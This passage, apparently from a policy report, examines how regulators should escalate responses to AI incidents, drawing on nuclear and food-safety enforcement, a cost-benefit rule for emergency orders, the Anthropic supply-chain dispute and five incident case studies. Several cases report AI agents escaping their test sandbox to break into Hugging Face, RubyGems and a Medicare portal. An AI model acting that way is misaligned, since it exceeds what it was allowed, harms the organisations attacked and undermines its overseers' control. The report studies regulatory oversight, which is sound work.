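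The theory also shows gaps in California's present law, which has a modest fine but no inspections as a milder step and no suspension as a harsher one. The Institute for Law & AI proposes adding some of the milder steps, which would let the state compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, and examine the systems involved with the help of outside experts.

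### Expected harm and proportionality

Risk-based regulation matches the response to expected harm, the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose one company promptly reports that a fault in its medical chatbot has a one-in-ten chance of killing 20 patients, an expected harm of two deaths. Another company has refused for months to correct an error in a document, though the error has harmed nobody. A regulator who looked only at cooperation would talk to the first company and get tougher with the second, while one who looked only at risk would take the chatbot offline that day and leave the document for later.

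Neither regulator's approach is enough on its own. The first company's honesty doesn't protect its patients, and if the second company never faces consequences, others will learn that they can defy the regulator over small things. Risk-based regulation also needs good estimates of risk, which are hard to make for a new model with no record of failures.

Courts use proportionality to judge what officials have done. In EU law, a measure must be suitable for its aim and no more burdensome than necessary, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. If cutting a model off from the internet would stop an attack just as well as switching it off, a complete shutdown fails the test of necessity, however serious the attack. The AI Act also applies the principle to fines, requiring the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation. Proportionality rules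 out excessive measures, but it may leave officials with several to choose from, and it doesn't determine how long they should wait for evidence.

### When gradual escalation fails

The most obvious problem with climbing a pyramid is that it takes time. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), point out that regulators facing a potentially catastrophic risk may have to go straight to the higher levels. The break-in at Hugging Face was over in three days, and many regulators give a company longer than that to answer a letter. Braithwaite has replied that starting at the base is only a presumption, which officials can set aside for compelling reasons. That answers the objection in principle, but officials still need a way to recognise a compelling reason.

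Automatic safeguards could save some time. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, recommends that AI companies copy the circuit breakers that halt trading in financial markets when prices move too far. An AI version would stop a system once it crossed a set risk threshold, without waiting for an official. It would work best for things a computer can count, such as connections to unapproved websites. There is no equally simple measure of whether an agent is deceiving its developer.

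Critics also say that regulators rarely use the top of the pyramid. In late 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of December, so that its owner could look for cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held back the high-pressure water, though nobody was hurt.

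A regulator may rarely impose severe sanctions because the threat of them works, as defenders of the enforcement pyramid can argue, or because it is afraid to act. What happens after a company refuses a milder request is better evidence of which explanation is right than the number of severe sanctions. For a widely used AI model, a threat to disable one dangerous function may be more believable than a threat to shut down the whole model.

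Severity is also different from blame. A careful developer's model can cause a disaster, while a reckless developer may be lucky and harm nobody. If a single scale reflects both, officials will either punish bad luck or overlook recklessness. They can avoid this by deciding separately how to protect people now and whether to punish anyone later. Davis-Besse stayed shut for about two years while its owner made repairs, and the NRC did not propose its $5.45 million fine until 2005. A careful developer may still feel punished if a shutdown costs it more than a fine would.

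### Recall classes for food and medicine

The FDA grades recalls only by how dangerous the product is. Companies start most recalls themselves, and FDA staff then assign each recall to one of three classes. They consider whether the product has already hurt anybody, who is exposed to it (with special attention to groups such as children and surgical patients), how serious and how likely the harm is, and whether it would be immediate or long-term.

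| Class | Danger from the product |
|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| II | Temporary or medically reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm |
| III | Harm is unlikely |

The danger also guides how far down the supply chain the recall should go (to wholesalers, shops or individual consumers), whether to warn the public, and how many recipients to contact to check that they received the recall notice, from all of them to none.

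The FDA classifies a recall by the harm the product is likely to cause, from Class I for a product likely to kill to Class III for a harmless one. It does not consider whether the manufacturer was careless or followed every rule. Cooperation does affect enforcement, because the FDA seldom needs its legal powers when a company is already recalling the product.

AI regulators could copy the FDA's use of recall depth. A fault in a model might require a correction by the developer only, by every business that built a product on the model, or by everyone who downloaded a copy. The recall classes would be harder to copy, because FDA staff can often draw on medical evidence about what a contaminant does to the body, but there is much less evidence about what a newly discovered fault in a model will do.

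### The nuclear regulator's action matrix

The NRC keeps danger and blame apart in two systems. For danger, it gives each inspection finding at a nuclear plant a colour, where possible according to how much the fault raised the estimated yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. Green means an increase of less than one in a million. White goes up to one in 100,000 and yellow up to one in 10,000, and anything higher is red. The agency combines these findings with measurements such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and looks up its response in an action matrix. In simplified form, the matrix works like this:

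| The plant's results | The NRC's response |
|---|---|
| All green | Routine inspections, while the operator corrects its own faults |
| One or two white | An extra inspection of how the operator found and fixed the cause |
| One yellow, or several white in the same area of safety | A broader inspection that looks for the same weakness elsewhere in the plant |
| One red, several yellow, or serious problems that persist | An extensive inspection and possibly a formal order |
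| Unacceptable overall performance | The plant may not operate |

Repeated faults count because several moderate results can move a plant down the table even if none of them is alarming alone.

The other system deals with violations that the colours don't capture well, such as lying to an inspector. The NRC assigns each violation a severity level from I, the worst, to IV. It considers the actual and possible consequences, whether the violation hindered the agency's work, and whether it was deliberate. A false report can therefore be rated as severe even if the reactor was never in danger.

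Cooperation then affects the fine. For serious violations, the NRC generally gives an operator one credit for finding the problem itself and another for correcting it promptly and fully. An operator with both credits normally pays nothing, one with a single credit pays the base amount, and one with neither pays double that.

The nuclear colour ratings rest on detailed models of how a reactor can fail. Nobody has a comparable model for a frontier AI system, so a rating of one in 100,000 would be little more than a guess. The matrix also suits problems that develop over months. AI regulators could still publish a table of responses in advance. Companies would then know how regulators would respond to a second moderate incident, and officials would find it harder to go easy on companies they favour or single out those they dislike.

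### A rule for acting before the facts are in

Neither the FDA's classes nor the NRC's matrix settles when to act during an emergency. Ortega's proposed incident regime has a government agency coordinate emergency containment "if appropriate", which leaves the same question open. A simple rule is to act when the harm expected during the delay, multiplied by the share of it that the measure would prevent, exceeds the cost of the measure, including the cost of being wrong:

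*p × h × t × s > c + (1 − p) × w*

- *p* is the chance that the danger is real.
- *h* is the harm per day or week if it is real and nobody acts.
- *t* is the delay, the time officials would need to investigate before deciding.
- *s* is the share of the harm that the measure would prevent.
- *c* is what the measure costs the company and its users, whether or not the danger is real.
- *w* is the extra cost if the danger is not real, such as customers who leave for good.

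The numbers in the next two examples are invented.

Suspending an AI system may not be worthwhile when the harm builds slowly. Suppose a regulator is 80% sure that a bank's software wrongly rejects loan applicants. If so, it does $200,000 of harm a week, and an investigation will take six weeks. The expected harm during the investigation is 80% of $1.2 million, or $960,000. Suspending the software would prevent 90% of that, or $864,000. But processing every application by hand would cost $3 million, and there is a 20% chance of a false alarm, which would cost another $1 million. The expected cost of suspension is therefore $3.2 million, more than the harm it would prevent. Even if the regulator were certain, suspension would prevent only $1.08 million of harm at a cost of $3 million.

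A milder order, requiring the bank to have staff check every rejection, does pass the test. It would prevent 70% of the expected harm, or $672,000, and cost the bank $360,000. The regulator can start with this order and escalate if the bank refuses, in line with the pyramid.

Suppose that in a fast-moving incident, officials think there is a 40% chance that a developer's agents are breaking into other companies' servers. A full investigation will take five days. If the agents are breaking in, they do $30 million of harm a day. Shutting the model down would prevent 80% of that harm. It would cost $4 million a day, plus another $2 million a day if the alarm is false.

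An order that lasts two days would prevent $19.2 million of the $24 million in harm expected in that time. Its expected cost would be $10.4 million, made up of $8 million plus a 60% chance of losing another $4 million. The order is worthwhile even though the alarm is more likely false than true. It would be worthwhile at any probability above about 23% that the alarm is true, so officials need only a rough estimate.

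Even if a shutdown passes the test, a milder measure might do better. Suppose the developer could cut its agents' known internet connections for $500,000 a day, but this would prevent only 30% of the harm because some agents have found other routes. Over two days, the net benefit would be $6.2 million, compared with $8.8 million for the shutdown, so officials should start with the shutdown in this case.

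They should also keep the order short. Assume that after two days they will know enough to put the chance of real danger at either 90% or 10%. The table compares four plans over all five days, counting only the shutdown.

| Plan | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Never shut down | $0 |
| Wait two days, then decide | $19.6 million |
| Shut down at once for five days | $22.0 million |
| Shut down at once for two days, then decide | $28.4 million |

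The short order does best because it prevents harm while officials learn more, then lets them act on what they learned. If the chance has risen to 90%, renewing the shutdown for three days prevents $64.8 million of harm for $12.6 million. If it has fallen to 10%, a renewal would cost more than twice what it prevents, so the shutdown should end. The cheaper block on internet connections would still be worth keeping.

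If an order expires unless officials renew it, they have to reconsider whether it is still needed. An order that continues until someone cancels it could stay in place for months because an official is afraid of ending it too soon.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule depends on accurate estimates, and officials with the power to act may lack the expertise to make them. The Future Society observes that much of the best technical expertise is in AI safety institutes that have no enforcement powers. Some harms also have no obvious monetary value. An official can price a lender's lost business more easily than an applicant's right to equal treatment.

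The value of *h* also depends on how much of the harm people can undo. Gomez and colleagues divide reversibility into four layers: whether people can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems, and restore society to its earlier state. After a theft of medical records, a hospital might stop the agents within an hour and rebuild its servers within a week, but it can't make the records private again. *h* should therefore include only the repair cost for the servers but the full lasting harm from the stolen records.

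The rule works least well for catastrophes. If officials assign a one-in-a-million chance to a loss of $100 trillion, the expected harm is $100 million, and they could use that number, which nobody can check, to justify almost any order. A law could require specific evidence, such as logs that show a model copying itself to an outside server, before officials may rely on an estimate that large.

Applying the rule to one incident at a time can also miss effects on later reporting. A shutdown that follows an honest report may discourage other reports, and officials should count that harm against the measure, though it is hard to estimate. They can reduce it by letting a cooperative developer contain the incident, where this is fast enough, and by promising that an emergency order doesn't imply a fine.

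### Combining the inputs

The following table combines the theories and systems above and does not come from any law in force. It separates the immediate protective measure from the later penalty.

| Input | Supports a milder response | Supports a stronger response | What it should mainly affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Small, contained harm | Deaths, large losses or fast spread | How strong the protective measure is |
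| Reversibility | The company can restore everything soon | Lasting loss, such as leaked private data | How early to act, and on how much evidence |
| Recurrence | First incident with this cause | The same cause after a promised repair | Whether to move up a step and inspect the repair |
| Fault | Reasonable precautions | Ignored warnings, recklessness or lies | The size of the penalty |
| Cooperation | Early report and open access to logs | Concealment or refusal | Whether to request or order, and any discount on the penalty |

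Suppose a careful developer reports within an hour that its agents are copying patients' records. The harm is serious and irreversible, so officials should make sure the agents stop at once, but they have little reason to fine the developer. Now suppose another developer hides a fault for the third time, but the fault has exposed only meaningless test data. Officials should impose a large fine and inspect the repair, but there is no emergency to justify a shutdown.

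Some combinations will remain difficult because the table has no rule for weighing one factor against another, such as a second incident against a company's strong cooperation. A regulator could set one, as the NRC does with its credits, but it would first need experience with real cases.

### When severe powers serve another purpose

A government can also use a severe power against a company that has had no incident. In early 2026, the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after a contract dispute.

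The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the dispute began. In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Anthropic's model Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the department's head, gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use a different law to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

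Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The department then issued formal designations under two statutes. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so the company sued in both California and Washington, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026).

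The government argues that it must be able to trust a supplier whose product it can't fully inspect. Thayer (2026) defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Two of the three appeals judges in Washington took a similar view at a hearing in May. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

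Those two judges ruled for the government on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The statute covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), explains that the majority took "manipulate" in its dictionary sense of skilful control, which requires no bad intent. The judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because this reading would cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. Frazier also thinks the majority was wrong, and adds that this reading could cover a software company that stops updating an old product.

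The California court had reached nearly the opposite result on 27 August, under the other statute. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The department had justified its three actions only with a four-page memo, written after two of them. In the memo, it warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, but undisputed evidence showed that the company can't access a model once the department has installed it. The closest thing to an incident in the government's case occurred in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The record contained no sign of malice, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

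Lin also considered when a government may act before hearing from the company. It may do so in a real emergency, for example to freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. Otherwise, it must first give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company reply. The decision rule also supports hearing from Anthropic first. No attack was under way, so a week's delay would have done little harm, and a reply could have corrected the mistake in the memo. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, notes that the judges in Washington upheld an immediate exclusion on urgent national security grounds.

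Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the Washington statute stands in the meantime. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* that the government plans to appeal the California ruling.

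Opponents of emergency powers over AI can cite this case as a warning. If officials could also switch off a company's models, they would have more leverage in the next contract dispute. Supporters can answer that the officials needed no AI law to do what they did. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the department used a rarely invoked security statute instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement. A narrow law written for AI incidents would at least give courts a definite standard for reviewing officials' actions.

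That answer is only partly convincing, since a new law would leave the older, vaguer ones in place unless Congress also narrowed them. Lawmakers could still limit the new power. The Future Society wants emergency powers to have explicit thresholds for activation. A statute could also require officials to identify the incident and give written reasons with the order, and forbid them from using the power to win contract terms. These limits wouldn't force a government to buy a product it doesn't want. Lin accepted that the department may choose its suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch to another.

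Misuse also damages the pyramid, which works only if a company can avoid the penalties at the top by cooperating on safety. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A developer that expects such punishment regardless of its safety record has less reason to report an incident to that government.

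## How governments have responded to AI incidents

Five incidents between 2023 and 2026 show which powers governments used and how soon they acted. One involved a robotaxi, one a chatbot and one an image generator, and the other two were break-ins by AI agents.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at around seven miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

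Officials heard about the crash almost immediately, but not about the dragging. Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the federal car safety regulator, NHTSA, the next day. Its staff played a video but did not point out the dragging, and the company's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. The DMV maintained that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. It learned of the rest from another agency and received the full recording on 13 October, 11 days after the crash.

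The DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet in August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, effective immediately. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The state's utilities commission suspended the company's driverless passenger service the same day, and Cruise stopped running driverless cars in the rest of the country two days later.

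NHTSA had opened an investigation in mid-October into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. The cars were already off the road, so the recall didn't immediately protect pedestrians, but it committed Cruise to fixing the software before the cars could return.

In 2024, Cruise paid penalties of $112,500 to the utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA, which also placed it under extra supervision for at least two years. It paid another $500,000 that year under an agreement with the Justice Department, in which it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, all for giving officials false or incomplete information.

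The suspension probably cost Cruise much more than the fines. Its chief executive resigned within a month, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash may have hastened a decision it would have made anyway.

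### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

A software fault on 20 March 2023 let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed payment details of about 1.2% of paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired the fault and published an account of the incident four days later.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, seems to have learned of the leak from public sources. Its order of 30 March, ten days after the leak, cites media coverage of ChatGPT, and the Garante later found that OpenAI had failed to notify it.

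The Garante used an emergency power under the EU's data protection law to order OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It gave the company 20 days to describe its remedies or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. The leak was only a small part of the Garante's case. The regulator also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training models on it, gave out false information about real people and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day.

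The Garante and OpenAI negotiated an end to the order. They met by video on 5 April, and six days later the Garante set out its conditions. Most were due by 30 April, including a clear privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age question for new users. OpenAI had longer to introduce proper age checks, with a plan due by the end of May and the checks in place by the end of September. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for not reporting the leak. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court.

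OpenAI had already stopped the leak before the shutdown, which instead put pressure on a company that had no office in the EU and, until then, little reason to hurry. The same list of conditions, with the same deadlines, might have achieved as much without cutting off users, but the Garante never tried that, so nobody can tell. The list did give OpenAI a definite way to get the order lifted, which a company needs if it is going to cooperate.

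### Grok's deepfakes, 2026

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X added a button that let users edit pictures with Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Users soon began making sexualised images of real people, including children.

Governments could learn of this incident without a company report because Grok posted many of the images publicly on X. Victims complained, journalists wrote about the images, and officials could see them. On 2 January, little more than a week after the button appeared, India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to explain its remedies. French ministers referred the images to prosecutors the same day.

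Other governments used whatever laws they had, in very different ways:

- **Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines** blocked Grok. Indonesia was first, on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later.
- **The United Kingdom's** communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. The government also promised to bring a law against creating such images into force that week.
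- **California's** attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and ordered xAI two days later to stop producing the images.
- **The European Commission** ordered X on 8 January to keep its documents about Grok. On 26 January it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.
- **French prosecutors** searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, as part of a wider investigation of the company that had begun in 2025.

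X changed Grok while most of these inquiries were just beginning. On 9 January it limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, which the British prime minister's office said had merely turned unlawful images into "a premium service". On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks later that month, and Indonesia followed on 1 February, with conditions. Despite X's changes, Reuters reporters who tested Grok in the second half of January could still get it to make sexualised images of people, even after telling it that those people had not consented.

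It is hard to say which government prompted X to act. X imposed the second and more important restriction four days after Indonesia's block and two days after Ofcom's announcement, on the day California began its investigation. X may have responded to all of them, or to the bad publicity.

### The EU and the Hugging Face breach, 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models would not take effect for about three weeks, so the Commission had to begin with discussions.

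On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had hacked three organisations, had each informed them before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI went public a day after identifying its agents, so it probably told the Commission within about a day of that discovery, though nearly two months after the first warning signs. The officials left open whether they would "follow up more formally".

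The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that it sent formal requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, would not name them. The Commission asked how developers stop people or an AI system from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Companies must answer, and if one doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

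Those questions were about general practice, but dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic by name, following the attacks. That day the Commission also convened a special meeting of its panel of independent scientists on loss-of-control incidents. The panel also discussed AI systems that help to improve themselves and whether people can still monitor new models.

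Sources then disagreed about what the Commission was doing. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) stated that the EU was "investigating" both companies. Three days later, Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, also said the EU was investigating, but described only requests for information. The AI Office had sent these after finding the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Asking a company formal questions about a break-in is an investigation in everyday language, but in law it is only a preliminary step.

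The Commission had opened no formal investigation by 6 December, four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

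The Commission's questions had become more specific. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The question about the number of incidents matters for OpenAI, which had not reported the attack on RubyGems. An incomplete answer would be riskier than an incomplete voluntary report, because the Commission can fine a company for giving it false information.

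Some groups want the Commission to move faster. Uuk describes an open letter in which the Future Society and two other organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, called for the "full escalation ladder", from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build up the capacity to check those declarations. The second request may be more urgent, since the Commission can't judge the replies it is now reading without some way to verify them.

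### Does the research exemption cover the tests?

The Commission also faces an argument that the AI Act doesn't apply. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, partly because of this exemption. He calls the gap structural because developers carry out their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release.

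There are at least three replies, one of which is that the attack involved a commercial product. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, stresses that GPT-5.6 Sol is a released product that people in Europe can use. OpenAI released the model just before the break-in, so it would have to argue that a test begun before the release stayed exempt afterwards. As with the reporting duty, this reply would not apply to an attack by a prototype alone.

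The article's exception for "testing in real world conditions" probably doesn't apply here, even though the agents were attacking real servers. The Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system "for its intended purpose", and nobody intended these agents to leave their sandbox. The exception seems to be aimed at planned trials, such as a hospital trying out diagnostic software on patients.

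The last reply does not depend on whether the test itself was exempt. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission might then argue that a company selling one of the most capable models must manage the risks of the work behind it. Legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. A court may have to decide, and a ruling against the Commission would confirm the gap that Küsters describes.

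Küsters suggests that the Commission explain how developers should report incidents in tests before release, rather than wait for a court to rule. It could do this in the Code of Practice, in guidance or through a separate mechanism. There is a precedent in aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as passenger flights. Guidance would be quick, but it could not override Article 2(8), so developers could still rely on the exemption.

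### Australia's Medicare portal, 2026

The Australian case may have caused the least direct harm of the five. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI itself told the government, through a notice sent to a public inbox.

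Sending the message to a public inbox could have delayed the response further. The staff who read it may deal mostly with routine enquiries and have no instructions for a message about a rogue AI agent. A reporting law can prevent this cheaply by naming an office to receive reports and keeping it staffed at all times.

OpenAI apologised. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government has proposed new rules for AI companies. Officials lost three months in this incident, and until the proposed rules become law, a developer that finds a similar breach will have no clearer instructions than OpenAI had.

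### The cases compared

| Case | Harm | How officials learned | Delay before they knew | First restriction on the product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | One person seriously injured | From Cruise, which left out the dragging | A day for the crash; up to 11 days for the dragging | Permits suspended after 22 days | Recall, about $2.1 million in penalties, later closure of the robotaxi service |
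| ChatGPT in Italy | Chat titles and some payment details exposed | Public sources | Ten days at most | Order to stop after ten days | Back after four weeks with changes; fine of €15 million, which OpenAI challenged |
| Grok | Sexualised images of many people, including children | Public posts, victims and the press | About a week | Blocked in Indonesia after just over two weeks | Feature restricted, blocks lifted, several investigations |
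| Hugging Face breach in the EU | Servers and private data compromised | From OpenAI | About a day after OpenAI knew; nine days after the break-in began | None | Requests for information; formal investigations planned |
| Medicare portal | Minor direct effects, according to the prime minister | From OpenAI, through a public inbox | About three months | None reported | Apology and proposed rules |

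Severity does not explain the differences well. The leak in Italy injured nobody and was over before the Garante acted, yet it led to the most complete shutdown. The Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of agents and dozens of servers, and the EU has so far responded with letters. A regulator could justify some of these differences by future danger instead of past harm. After the San Francisco crash, hundreds of other cars had the same faulty software and could have dragged somebody else the next day. That argument supports the DMV's decision but not the Garante's, at least as far as the leak is concerned.

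Severity seemed to matter when the DMV dealt with Cruise twice. It asked Cruise to halve its fleet after the collision with the fire engine and suspended its permits after the dragging. But the DMV also believed that Cruise had misled it after the second incident, so either the worse injury or the missing facts could explain the suspension.

The powers available to officials better explain how governments responded. The DMV could suspend a permit that Cruise needed, and the Garante could halt data processing before holding a hearing. Neither agency needed a new law or a definition of an AI incident. The EU's AI Office got its powers only after the Hugging Face breach and still doesn't know whether those powers cover internal tests.

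Grok is the most useful comparison because every government was responding to the same product and the same harm, so severity can't explain why their responses differed. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, while Ofcom and the Commission opened investigations. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but it generally needs a court order to block a service. These countries also differ in their laws on pornography and in how readily they block websites, so legal powers may not fully explain the different responses.

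Publicity helped start the response in Italy and in the Grok case, where officials had no company report to rely on, but it did not determine how far they went. The Hugging Face breach was front-page news around the world, but the coverage did not give the Commission powers it lacked in July. Publicity may have a larger effect on legislation. Australia proposed its rules after a breach with minor effects, and California began to reconsider its reporting law after a breach that fell below the law's threshold.

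Candour had its clearest effect on penalties. Cruise's payments to the three agencies were all for incomplete or false reporting, and Italy's fine was partly for a missing notification. It is less clear whether candid companies are treated more leniently. OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face breach promptly and has faced no restriction there, but the Commission could not have imposed one under the AI Act at the time. The planned investigations cover both OpenAI and Anthropic, and both had informed the Commission before going public. If both are fined heavily, other developers may conclude that early notice did not help them.

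Five cases are not enough to separate these explanations reliably. The cases differ in country, technology and year as well as in severity and candour, and three involve the same company. They were also selected because they are well documented, which makes publicity look more common than it is. The comparison leaves out incidents that companies kept secret or that officials resolved with a phone call, and those might show that candour matters more. The outcomes in the EU and Australia are still open.

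The Commission now has the powers it lacked in July, so its next decision should provide better evidence than any of the five cases. If it opens proceedings and a court rules that internal tests are exempt, the main obstacle will have been a lack of legal power. If it closes the matter without testing the exemption, reluctance to act will be the more likely explanation.
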